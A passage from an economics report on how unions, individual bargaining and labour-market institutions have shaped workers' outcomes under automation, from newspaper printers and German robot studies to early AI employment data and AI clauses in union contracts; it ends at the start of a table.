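A lifetime job guarantee also did not make it safe to strike. In July 1995 about 2,500 members of six unions walked out at the Detroit News and the Detroit Free Press. The papers hired replacements and kept publishing. When the unions ended the strike in February 1997, the papers did not give all the strikers their jobs back. Those not rehired included printers whose earlier contracts had promised them work for life.

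In August 1998 the NLRB ruled that the newspapers' unfair labour practices had provoked the strike, which would have entitled the strikers to their old jobs and back pay. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 2000, five years after the walkout.

By then the printers had made their own deal. In February 1999 CWA, the union that had absorbed the ITU, announced a ten-year contract for the 130 compositors. About 90 with lifetime guarantees could take $70,000 and at least some years of free health cover if they retired early. The guarantee had not kept them at work during the dispute, but the newspapers still had to pay to end it. The $70,000 was worth more than the $15,000 of 1974, or about $50,000 in 1999 prices.

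The Chicago Tribune's 240 printers walked out in the mid-1980s, when the paper sought more control over hiring and assignments in the composing room. More than three years later, the Associated Press's *Chicago Tribune Settles Long Dispute With Union* reported that the 119 still on strike could choose a cash buyout or an annuity for life, with medical insurance. Fifty who had stayed at the paper after the union offered to return in 1986 could keep their jobs or take $30,000. So even printers who could no longer stop a paper from publishing could eventually get money from it.

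### Whether printers needed a union to be paid

The Miami Herald's printers had no union. On 26 July 1976 the paper switched from Linotypes to computers overnight, and its need for printers dropped from about 225 to 120. The journalist Otis White reported in a 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation that the Herald dismissed nobody. Printers could leave with two weeks' pay for each year of service, or stay and probably move to another department, with their wages frozen until their new colleagues' pay caught up. White found that pasting up pages took about six months to learn, compared with a five-year apprenticeship for the old trade. One printer who stayed and moved to another manual job told him that in his forties it was "too late in life to start all over again".

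In *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, a RAND study of daily newspapers, Dertouzos and Quinn (1985) concluded that this was typical, and that workers displaced by the technology were likely to get some compensation if they had long-term relationships with their employer. Whether they were compensated did not depend on how they were organised, though conditions at the newspaper could affect the form of the compensation. If that is right, workers have little reason to resist new technology.

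The terms varied widely, however. Studies of what printers earned later in life are scarce, so it is best to compare the offers. A Herald printer with 20 years' service could leave with 40 weeks' pay, five times what the union won for the New York printers who lost their jobs in the 1966 merger, when their employers were in trouble. A 50-year-old at The Times in 1974 could count on work at the union rate until he retired, and that promise did not depend on his employer's goodwill. At the Herald, he would have faced a wage freeze and then a second round of cuts, because managers expected page-layout software to reduce the composing room to about 35 people and planned to offer the same severance again.

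The Herald may have made its offer partly because of the ITU. A Florida publisher who dismissed 100 printers without compensation in 1976 would have given the remaining printers a good reason to join the union.

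## Statistical studies of unions and automation

The dock and newspaper contracts protected people already on the payroll, and those who lost out were largely people whom employers never hired. A few famous agreements aren't enough to tell how often that happens, so economists have looked for the same pattern in national employment records and surveys. Most of this evidence concerns factory workers and industrial robots, and very little concerns AI.

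### Young workers in unionised American cities

Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, compared American metropolitan areas from 1980 onwards by the share of routine manual workers who had union representation. Routine manual jobs, such as operating a machine, follow set instructions and are therefore easier to automate. The union rate for these workers was 29 percentage points higher in an area at the 90th percentile than in one at the 10th. Huetsch allowed for differences in industries, in the make-up of the workforce in 1980 and in exposure to industrial robots.

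Between 1980 and 1990, the share of routine manual jobs held by people under 30 fell by about four percentage points more in highly unionised areas than in less unionised ones, a difference equal to 11% of their 1980 share. Their pay also fell more in the unionised areas, by nine percentage points relative to the average wage of workers over 50 and by six relative to that of everyone over 30. The difference in pay had disappeared by 2010, but unionised areas were still short of workers under 50. The people whom employers had not hired in the 1980s would have been in their forties by then.

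Huetsch's explanation is that union contracts make layoffs expensive, so firms shrink by hiring less. Suppose a factory has 400 workers, ten of each age from 20 to 59. Every year ten retire and ten 20-year-olds replace them. With new machines, the factory will need only 360 workers in ten years. If it cuts jobs evenly across all ages, a quarter of its workers will still be under 30. If it avoids layoffs by hiring six people a year instead of ten, only a sixth will be under 30.

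A firm that expects to automate later has a further reason to stop hiring early, since it will then have fewer workers to dismiss. Huetsch found that routine manual jobs disappeared sooner in unionised areas. By 1990 their share of all employment had fallen by 2.5 percentage points more in those areas than in less unionised ones, a difference equal to 40% of the average fall. Less unionised areas then lost these jobs faster, which narrowed the difference to about one point by 2019. On this evidence, unions did not save routine jobs in the long run, and they may have made the losses happen sooner.

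The timing of the data weakens the case for cause and effect. Huetsch measured union rates between 1995 and 2005, long after the changes he wanted to explain had begun. He got similar results with data going back to 1986, but even those data start six years too late. Plants that stopped hiring in the early 1980s kept an older workforce, and older workers were more likely to have union jobs, so low hiring could have produced high union rates instead of the reverse. The recession of the early 1980s also hit heavily unionised industrial cities hard, and adjusting for each area's mix of industries may not fully remove its effect.

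Evidence from individual workplaces makes his mechanism more plausible. *Unions and Automation Risk* followed establishments over time and found that automation could lead an employer to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there was a union.

Huetsch also built a model of the economy to estimate each generation's loss from automation, measured as the share of consumption a worker would give up for the rest of her life to avoid it. Where unions are weak, workers who took a routine job just before the machines arrived would give up almost 10% in 2000. They chose the job without knowing that automation was coming, and they would lose their accumulated skill by switching. Strong unions reduce incumbents' losses by up to 4% of lifetime consumption, most for workers close to retirement, but increase entrants' losses by up to 2%.

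Entrants lose less than incumbents gain because entrants can choose another occupation. But those who do so compete for other jobs, and in the model they lower pay there by an extra 0.3% by 2000. Huetsch set the cost of layoffs so that the model would reproduce the faster fall in routine jobs in the 1980s, so its match with that fall is not evidence for the model. He did not fit the model to workers' ages, but its 3.2-point drop in the share of under-30s was close to the drop of roughly four points in the data.

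### Robots in German regions and factories

In Germany, unions seem to have protected young workers as well as older ones. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. It used each region's mix of industries to estimate how many robots the region received, and robot installations in other rich countries to separate the effect of the technology from local conditions. Each new robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but growth in services offset the losses. Manufacturing workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new and better-paid occupation. Most of the lost factory jobs were ones that young people would have taken, and more young people went to university or started work in services instead.

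They then split the regions by the share of workers in a union in 1993. The table gives the effect of one extra robot per 1,000 workers on manufacturing employment, per 100,000 jobs the region had in 1994, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Group of manufacturing workers | More unionised regions | Less unionised regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the plant they worked for in 1994 | +260 | +130 |
| Moved to another manufacturing plant | −260 | −290 |
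| Entered the labour market after 1994 | −130 | −420 |
| Came from other sectors, regions or unemployment | −120 | −170 |
| All manufacturing jobs | −260 | −750 |

By these estimates, robots destroyed almost three times as many factory jobs where unions were weaker, and the largest difference was in jobs for new entrants. However, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the gap in any one row. Dauth and colleagues note that unionised regions may also differ in other ways. They treat union membership as a sign of strong worker protection in general, including active works councils.

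*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) examines the role of works councils in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. A German works council can veto a dismissal, though a labour court can overrule the veto. It also has a say over working hours and monitoring, but no mandate to negotiate wages. About 40% of the workforce has a works council.

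One study compared each production worker at a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker, in the same occupation and industry, at a plant that did not. It covered 17,721 workers and analysed plants with and without a works council separately. At plants with a council, workers were about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer if the plant had adopted robots. There was no such gain at plants without a council, where workers affected by robot adoption were about one percentage point less likely to have any job after three years.

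Older workers benefited most from councils. Without a council, robots reduced the chance that a worker aged 55 or over had a job by about three percentage points, while younger workers who left usually found new work. Councils also kept the pay of older and routine workers about 3.5% higher, mainly by preventing cuts.

The benefit was greatest for workers the firm could easily replace. When few people were looking for work in the relevant occupations, plants with and without a council kept their workers at similar rates. This fits the bargaining theory, because a firm that would struggle to find replacements has a poor outside option and its own reasons to keep people, so a council adds little.

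Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that works councils discouraged robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. One reason may be that a council makes displacement costly, so plants avoid machines that replace many people for a small saving. Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their staff than plants without one. The gap was about five percentage points before the robots arrived and widened to about 15 points around the time they did.

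Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, and although Findeisen and colleagues adjusted for size, other differences could explain part of the result. The study also covers only people who had worked at their plant for at least two years before the robots arrived, so a council that protected them by persuading the firm to stop hiring would look as successful as one that protected them through retraining.

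### Whether unions slow adoption

In Europe, worker representation more often goes with more automation than with less, even though an employer should have fewer machines if its union can block them or claim much of the income they generate. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a survey of more than 20,000 European establishments and found that those with shop-floor employee representation made more use of robots and other advanced digital tools. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also reported more training and more changes to production processes, with no evidence of job losses.

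The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether representation came before the technology. Well-run firms may be more likely to have both. Belloc and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the idea that representation discourages adoption. They suggest that representation changes working practices in ways that help people and machines work together.

In Norway, unions may have sped up technological change, though not in a way that favours the workers most at risk. *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (Kostøl and Svarstad, 2023) uses data on every Norwegian workplace from 2000 to 2014. Changes to the tax rules for union members during this period altered membership for reasons unrelated to any employer's technology. This makes the comparison stronger than one between firms that already differ in how unionised they are.

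*Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace* summarises a paper which found that unions raised the pay of workers in routine jobs relative to their colleagues. Because routine workers usually earn less, this narrowed pay gaps within the workplace, and employers responded by shifting towards non-routine workers. According to the summary, the narrower gaps accelerated technological change. The insurer in the earlier example likewise automated more jobs when its union raised pay to $80.

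Unions also affected the number of routine workers through something other than pay. Kostøl and Svarstad take this as some support for theories in which a union prevents the firm from choosing its workforce freely once the wage is set, such as McDonald and Solow's theory of joint bargaining over pay and jobs. So the same union can make routine workers more expensive and limit how far the employer cuts their jobs in response.

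Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2023) studied 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. They found that where union membership was high, the spread of robots was associated with a larger fall in industrial employment among younger workers and those who had left school early. Unemployment also fell more in countries with low membership. In strongly unionised countries, robots mainly benefited people with university-level education and long experience.

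That is a reason not to assume a union protects everyone at risk, but the comparison is limited because countries with strong unions also differ in their schools, benefits and dismissal laws. Any of these could make it harder for a young person with few qualifications to find factory work.

### Patents and investment after American union elections

American evidence on investment is less favourable to unions. In *Do unions affect innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian studied 8,809 union elections held between 1980 and 2002 with at least 100 voters each. Like Frandsen's work on pay and departures, the study relies on close elections, on the assumption that a difference of a few votes is close to chance.

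Three years after a union victory, firms produced 8.7% fewer patents, and other patents cited theirs 12.5% less often. Research spending fell, some of the more inventive staff left, and those who remained or joined produced less. The firms also moved research away from the states where unions had won. In states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions, the effect was not statistically significant.

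Scientists and engineers in private firms rarely belong to unions, so the voters were mostly production workers. Bradley and colleagues suggest three ways their union could still affect research. Firms may invest less because they expect the union to claim part of the return, as in the hold-up argument. Workers who are harder to dismiss may put in less effort. If the union narrows pay gaps, inventive people may leave, as skilled workers do in the 2001 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, although the inventive people may not belong to the union.

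The main objection is that close elections may be manipulated. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found evidence of manipulation that favoured employers when Republicans controlled the NLRB and unions at other times. If someone can tip a close election, the winners and losers may already differ before the vote. Bradley and colleagues found no clear sign of manipulation, but their test can perform poorly when the data come in whole numbers, as votes do. Frandsen designed his test to handle such data.

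The percentages are also hard to interpret. The average firm in the sample produced about 0.34 patents a year, so most had none in a given year. To keep those firms in the calculation, Bradley and colleagues added one to every count before taking logarithms, and changes measured that way do not convert directly into percentages. Patents are a poor measure of automation, since a factory can install machines that another company invented.

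The objection that close elections are a poor guide to unions in general applies here too. *A Recent Study Says Unionized Companies Actually Pay Less*, in the labour-sympathetic magazine In These Times, adds that most of these votes probably take place at single workplaces, where a union has less leverage over pay.

Share prices support the idea that close elections are unusual. Lee and Mas, in *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, estimated that union victories between 1961 and 1999 reduced a firm's stock-market value by at least $40,500 per unionised worker on average, but that narrow victories had an effect close to zero. The average union may therefore affect a firm much more than close elections suggest, although some of the lost value may have gone to workers as higher pay instead of being wasted. But if investors expected little to change after a narrow win, a lasting fall in innovation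 is surprising.

Employers' reactions could be part of the answer. Wang and Young, who study why workplaces close after unionising, note that economists have found little evidence that union election victories raise wages or lower productivity much. They point out that some firms can avoid a new union instead of working with it. For example, a company might move its laboratory to another state in response to the vote, perhaps before the union has asked for anything.

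The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research institute that favours free markets, makes a broader case against strong American unions in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025). Palagashvili and Sharfuddin reviewed 147 studies and concluded that powerful unions have raised pay but slowed job growth and reduced investment in research and long-lived equipment, and that their effect on firms' survival is mostly negative. Between 1950 and 2000, the share of American manufacturing jobs in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes, fell, and they attribute about 55% of that fall to conflict between unions and employers.

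That figure comes from one study, by the economist Simeon Alder and colleagues, and depends on the study's model of the economy. The review also cites recent cases such as UPS, which announced 12,000 job cuts five months after reaching a deal with its union. Without a similar firm that had no such deal for comparison, it is unclear how many of those jobs UPS would have cut anyway. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin also report that the union pay advantage has shrunk and may now be close to zero. If so, high union wages would explain past job losses better than present ones.

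They blame the American rule of exclusive representation rather than collective bargaining itself, and prefer the more cooperative arrangements they see in Germany and Britain. The German robot studies partly support this view. A works council cannot demand higher wages once the firm has paid for its machines, so the hold-up problem is milder, and workers take their share of the gains as job security. But German councils have legal powers over dismissals that American unions have to win by contract. A reform that ended exclusive representation without granting similar powers would leave American workers with less protection than either system gives now.

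### Pay at firms without a union

Comparing union workers with non-union workers misses any effect that unions have on the non-union workers. Green, Sand and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this effect in *The Impact of Unions on Non-Union Wage Setting*. Non-union firms may pay more to keep unions out. They may also have to pay more because their workers could leave for a union job nearby.

Green and colleagues compared non-union pay in the same industry across American cities that lost union jobs at different rates. They predicted each city's losses from its initial mix of jobs and from national trends, so that local booms and slumps would not distort the result. Holding education, experience, race and gender constant, the average real wage of people starting jobs fell by 16% between 1980 and 2010. Union decline accounted for about a third of that fall, or roughly five percentage points.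 At least half of the effect of union decline came through lower pay at non-union firms.

Nearly all of the spillover came through workers' outside options. Even in 1980, a given firm was too unlikely to face a union election for fear of one to raise pay by much. Any source of good jobs nearby would therefore have a similar effect, and Green and colleagues mention ending the non-compete agreements that stop workers moving to a rival. Their estimates leave out the possibility that union decline made labour cheaper and so led firms to advertise more jobs, which would have pushed wages back up.

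Automation can reduce these spillovers by eliminating union jobs. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) found that union membership fell in the regions of western Europe most exposed to robots. Employment moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, while membership within each industry showed no clear fall. If Green and colleagues' findings apply there, a robot that replaces union members also lowers the pay of non-union workers who might have taken those jobs. For example, a non-union claims handler would lose some bargaining power when a unionised insurer nearby automates, even if her own employer does not.

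Union election wins may also narrow pay gaps beyond the workplaces that vote. *Regression Discontinuity Aggregation* (2025) used close elections to show that a rise in newly unionised workers reduces wage inequality across their whole industry within a state.

### Early evidence on AI

Research on unions and AI is at an earlier stage. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used survey answers from 28,007 European employees. People in occupations that generative AI could help with were more likely to use it if they had a say in how their work was organised, even compared with others in the same broad occupation. Their skills and the amount of abstract thinking in their jobs also mattered. The result resembles Belloc and colleagues' finding on robots, but it concerns individual involvement, which can exist without a union. The study also did not measure who loses work to AI.

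In May 2026 Equitable Growth, an American research institute sympathetic to unions, published *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*, which cites one of the institute's own studies as evidence that unionised workers have better protection against potential threats from AI. Much of the support it describes consists of case studies and a 2024 survey by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who asked union workers whether their contracts covered AI management or surveillance. The industries where workers most often reported clauses on surveillance were not the ones where they reported the most surveillance. The effect of such clauses on jobs will show only after employers have had the chance to automate.

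The robot studies also provide little evidence about highly paid professionals, because Huetsch studied routine manual workers and Findeisen and colleagues studied production staff. If their results also apply to professionals, a works council or union would help engineers most when their skills have just become common and least when their skills are scarce.

### Where the designs agree and clash

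In both German studies, workers who already had a job fared better with representation, and the ageing of unionised workforces in Huetsch's data fits the same pattern. The findings on entrants conflict. Where unions were strong, young workers lost more in Huetsch's study of American cities and in Haapanala and colleagues' comparison of countries, but less in Dauth and colleagues' study of German regions.

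The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Huetsch held the total loss of routine jobs constant and measured how young the remaining workforce was, while Dauth and colleagues counted jobs. A region can keep more jobs for young people and still end up with an older workforce if it keeps even more of its older workers.

Institutions probably matter too. An American union contract usually covers one company or plant, and the employer can open its next plant in a state where unions are weak. Germany relies more on sector-wide bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry, so an employer gains less by moving within the country and has more reason to retrain its staff and keep its plant growing, which creates jobs. However, Haapanala and colleagues found that unions hurt young people on average across Europe, using data that include Germany, so strong unions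 alone do not produce the German result.

The evidence on technology also conflicts. Worker representation accompanies more robots in Europe, while union election victories reduce patents in the United States. One possible reason is that a works council that has existed for decades and cannot negotiate wages differs from a union that has just narrowly won a bitter election. Firms may also be willing to install proven robots in a unionized plant but locate uncertain research, which takes years to produce returns, elsewhere.

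Each study design also has a weakness that the others only partly offset. Payroll records track existing employees closely but omit people the firm never hired. Regional and national data include those people, but in these data it is hardest to separate the effect of unions from other local or national conditions.

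## Studies of individual negotiation: who gains and what it cannot secure

The studies of unions and automation compare workers who have a union with workers who don't, but they show little of what people without a union win by bargaining alone. For *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) asked managers at 772 German firms how much a new hire could get beyond what her qualifications and fit for the job would justify, and how much the firm would raise an employee's pay to match an outside offer. They linked the answers to a survey of nearly 10,000 full-time German workers and to social security records. They counted a firm as bargaining individually if it would pay people in the same position differently even though it thought them equally productive.

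Most firms bargain in this sense, and they have the most room to negotiate with people who are hard to replace. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations based on the published shares of bargaining and non-bargaining firms that have a collective agreement.

| Group | Firms that bargain individually | Typical room to raise pay | Share that bargain, firms with a collective agreement | Share that bargain, firms without one |
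|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | 55% | 3% | 45% | 60% |
| Experienced staff | 85% | 7% | 80% | 89% |
| Managers | 95% | 13% | 94% | 95% |

German collective agreements leave room for individual bargaining, because the law lets employers pay more than the agreed rate and many agreements now let them pay less in some circumstances. Managers usually aren't covered, which fits the lack of any difference in their row between firms with and without agreements. Everyone else, especially new entrants, bargains individually less often in firms with agreements, though other differences between the firms may explain part of that. An experienced German engineer can therefore often negotiate a personal raise above a union minimum.

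### Who gets more by asking

Among workers hired in the previous three years, 69% told their employer what they expected to earn before it made an offer. After the offer, 36% asked for more and 26% got it. These requests raised starting pay by about 1.5% on average across all the workers, including those who never asked.

Roughly four in five workers who had received an outside offer in the previous six months neither changed employer nor got a raise, although some of those offers were presumably worse than the job they had. Nine percent changed employer. About a third of the others tried to use the offer to get more from their current firm, and 13% of all those who stayed succeeded.

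Caldwell and colleagues compared workers in the same occupation and workplace. Those who thought it would be easy to find a better job were nine percentage points more likely to have asked for a raise in the previous six months than those who thought it would be hard, and eight points more likely to have got one. They were no more likely to get a raise without asking. The Nash formula accounts for a worker's alternatives but not for her willingness to ask.

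Women were six percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation and workplace to have asked for and received a raise. When the survey showed everyone a salary range for a hypothetical job, women still asked for less than men relative to their current pay, so publishing pay ranges would probably not close the gap.

At firms that bargained individually, women earned about 5% less than men in the same occupation and workplace, while at firms that did not, they earned about the same. The comparison includes few firms without individual bargaining, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Caldwell and colleagues' main estimate is smaller, at three percentage points. Fixed pay also does not address the sorting of men and women into different jobs. When the comparison is not limited to the same occupation and workplace, women earned about 7% less even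 at firms with fixed pay.

American evidence also suggests that individual bargaining works mainly for high earners. Equitable Growth (2021) describes research on people in Washington State who held two jobs. When pay rose at the second job, the top quarter of earners got a raise at their main job, because they were expensive to replace. The bottom quarter were more likely to quit their main job instead.

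### How to measure an option nobody took

A worker's outside option is hard to study because nobody observes the job she would otherwise have taken. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, inferred it from where similar people work. Their German records covered workers' age, gender, schooling, citizenship and training, and each job's industry, tasks, employer and distance from the worker's home. They mixed real worker-job pairs with random ones and estimated what distinguished the real pairs, which gave them the probability that each kind of worker holds each kind of job. A worker has few options if people like her are all in a few kinds of job near home.

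They summarised the probabilities in an index:

OOI = −Σ f(z|x) log[f(z|x)/g(z)]

Here f(z|x) is the probability that a worker with characteristics x holds a job of type z, and g(z) is that type's share of all jobs. If a worker is equally likely to hold any job within a share p of the economy, the index is log p. The average was −4.82, equivalent to 0.8% of all jobs. A worker one standard deviation above the average could expect to find work in 2.1% of jobs, compared with 0.3% for a worker one standard deviation below.

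The index uses no wage data, so Caldwell and Danieli could test whether it predicts wages. They compared people in the same industry who lived in regions with different mixes of other industries, some of which were growing nationally. Having 10% more options raised a worker's pay by about 1.7%.

Caldwell and Danieli used mass layoffs as a second test, because a layoff forces people to take their outside option. They followed 13,404 workers from 581 German layoffs in which a plant with at least 50 staff shrank by 30% or more in a year. In the first month, these workers lost 80% of their income on average. The researchers then compared workers laid off by the same plant. One year later, a worker whose index of outside options was one unit higher than a former coworker's, which means about 2.7 times as many options, was earning more by about 10% of her old pay. She was only about 1.5% more likely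 to have a job, so most of her advantage came from finding a better-paid one.

Doctors and pilots earn a lot but score low on the index of job options because their training suits few other jobs. Workers with more schooling had more options on average, but only because they were willing to take jobs further from home. If everyone had been equally willing to commute or move, the less educated would have had more options.

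Workers also misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German workers how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. They compared the answers with the pay changes of coworkers who had left and been briefly unemployed. Workers who would have faced a 10% change in pay expected a change of only 1%. They apparently assumed that other employers paid about the same as their own.

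Underestimating what other employers pay holds down wages at low-paying firms. Workers at a firm near the bottom quarter for pay underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about ten percentage points. When Jäger and colleagues told a randomly chosen group what similar workers earned, people corrected their beliefs and changed their plans. Each ten-point rise in what a worker thought she could earn elsewhere made her 2.6 percentage points more likely to say she would quit. The researchers did not track whether anyone did.

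Workers at firms that pay well make the opposite mistake. A worker who would have to accept 20% less elsewhere may expect to lose only 2%, and so have little interest in negotiating severance while she still has a strong position.

### Wisconsin's teachers after 2011

The closest thing to a direct test among professionals comes from Wisconsin, which ended most collective bargaining for teachers with Act 10 in 2011. Unions could no longer negotiate salary schedules, which had set pay by seniority and academic qualifications. They could bargain only over base pay, and the law capped its growth at inflation. To keep representing teachers, a local union had to win the votes of a majority of everyone it represented each year.

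School districts gained these powers as their old contracts ran out, on dates unrelated to the law, so the economist Barbara Biasi could compare districts already free to change pay with others that were not. By 2015 about half the districts still used a pay schedule, and the rest set pay as they saw fit.

Biasi (2021), in *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*, found that flexible pay in Wisconsin raised the salaries of the best teachers, attracted good teachers from other districts and improved students' results. She judged teachers by how much their students' test scores grew. The districts did not calculate this measure, so administrators must have recognised good teachers in some other way.

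*Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*, Biasi's article in Education Next, reports that moves between districts more than doubled. Teachers who moved to flexible-pay districts after the change were more than one standard deviation more effective than those who had moved there before it, and they got a significant raise. Teachers who moved to districts with a salary schedule saw no change in pay. The Wisconsin Institute for Law and Liberty, a conservative legal group, contrasts Appleton, which moved towards market pay, with Oshkosh, which kept the old system and lost out on good teachers.

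Most teachers' pay fell. Act 10 raised their pension contributions from nothing to about 6% of salary and also raised their health-care contributions. The pension contribution alone would have left a teacher who won a 5% raise taking home about 1% less than before. The loss of the pay schedules also cut gross salaries by 7.5% and future pensions by 5.8% for teachers old enough to retire. The share of those teachers who retired each year rose from 15% to 34%, and the share of all teachers who left the state's public schools rose from 5% to 9%.

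Under the old schedules, male and female teachers with the same experience and qualifications in the same kind of post earned the same. Biasi and the economist Heather Sarsons found that a pay gap opened after flexible pay began. It was small on average but larger for younger teachers, and if it lasted, it would cost a woman about a year's pay over a 35-year career. The women were slightly more effective than the men and just as likely to change districts. They were less likely to negotiate, but only where the superintendent was a man. In schools or districts run by women, the gap was almost zero.

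Act 10 is an imperfect test of how teachers fare without a union. Every district lost collective bargaining over pay schedules, so comparing flexible-pay districts with the rest measures the effect of individual pay but misses the losses that a weaker union caused teachers in both groups. Districts also chose their pay systems, although they did not choose when their contracts expired. The American Economic Association reports that Biasi does not see her results as a wholesale case against school unions.

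The main limitation of this evidence for displacement is that Wisconsin still needed its teachers. A good teacher in Oshkosh could get a raise by moving to Appleton because the district there wanted to hire her, but that would not have been possible if both districts had been replacing teachers with software.

### How strong skilled workers' alternatives are now

The evidence on AI so far differs sharply by age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, shows that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about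 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff, and base pay has changed little. Employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge picked up through practice, which current AI may be less able to reproduce than textbook knowledge.

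Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

There is little sign of displacement across the whole workforce. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Job postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. According to the brief, however, AI may be partly responsible for the hard job market for new graduates,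 whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

Newer data have not settled the question. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

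These findings can be compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a shop is not unemployed. But studies of hiring also conflict. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists some studies that found declines for young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after chatbots appeared.

Research on individual firms and applications is more informative about bargaining. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Another study it cites found that after ChatGPT appeared, the more exposed occupations received more applications but fewer positive responses.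 Applicants in those occupations have a weaker outside option even if they eventually find a job.

Most experienced professionals can therefore probably still use the prospect of another job to bargain. New entrants are in a worse position, and German firms already had the least room to bargain with them. Experienced professionals may not keep their advantage if AI learns the parts of their work that now depend on practice, and these data do not show how they would fare.

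### When everyone's alternatives shrink together

An individual's threat to leave is strongest when only her own employer is in trouble. The workers in Caldwell and Danieli's layoff study lost their jobs at a single plant while most other employers carried on as before. Caldwell and Danieli's index measures a worker's outside options by where similar people have worked in the past. If AI reduced hiring at all those employers at once, a programmer's index could stay high for a while after she could no longer get a job there.

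As a rough guide, their wage estimate implies that a specialist's pay would fall by about 11% if AI halved the number of jobs open to her (0.17 × log 0.5 = −0.118). This excludes any fall in what her work is worth to her employer. The estimate is also based on ordinary shifts between industries, so the true figure for a much larger shock could be quite different.

Her employer's alternative to keeping her improves at the same time, because the program that removes jobs elsewhere can also do her work, as in the insurer example. She cannot prevent this by negotiating better. If workers judge their options by their current pay, as Jäger and colleagues found, many will also notice the change only when they start looking for another job.

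### What one person can and cannot get

A skilled worker does best to negotiate protection before she needs it, either at hiring or when a rival firm wants to hire her. Pay is the easiest term to win, and it can include a stake in the company. Among German workers who had recently accepted a new job, 24% got the firm to improve a bonus or stock options before they signed, and 21% got more holiday or remote work. Shares can compensate a worker whose employer profits by automating her job, but only if she already owns them outright, because companies commonly cancel a departing employee's unearned shares.

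A skilled worker can also ask for severance, though she will probably pay for it in lower wages. If her employer thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will automate her job, promising her a year's salary in severance costs it about 10% of her salary annually. The typical German firm could adjust an experienced worker's pay by only 7%, which would buy about eight months' severance and leave nothing for a raise. The firm may also know more than she does about its automation plans, which would make it hard for her to tell whether the price is fair.

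Minimum staffing, early notice for a whole department and limits on how a firm may use an AI system are much harder for one person to win, because they cover everyone. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers, and a rule that delays their replacement by a year is worth $20,000 to each of them but costs the firm $1 million. If the programmers bargained together and each gave up $15,000 in pay, the firm would receive $1.5 million and each programmer would be $5,000 better off. A programmer bargaining alone would offer at most $20,000, so the firm would refuse.

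Each programmer would also prefer that someone else pay for the rule, since she would benefit from it either way. A few people a firm cannot do without might still be able to demand such a rule, but the firm would owe the promise only to them and could get out of it by buying out their contracts.

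## What union contracts of 2023 to 2026 say about AI

A programmer bargaining alone could hardly negotiate a rule on how her firm uses AI, but unions have been winning such rules since 2023. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, which represents journalists and other media workers, told Axios that between 85 and 90 of its contracts include explicit terms on AI. Screenwriters, actors, health workers, university staff and video-game workers also have AI terms in their contracts.

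The table gives an example of each main type of clause, roughly from weakest to strongest. The university wording comes from the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT AI Toolkit* (2026), which collects recent contract terms. The hospital wording comes from Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025). The screenwriters' example comes from the Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members.

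| Type | Who it covers | Wording | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
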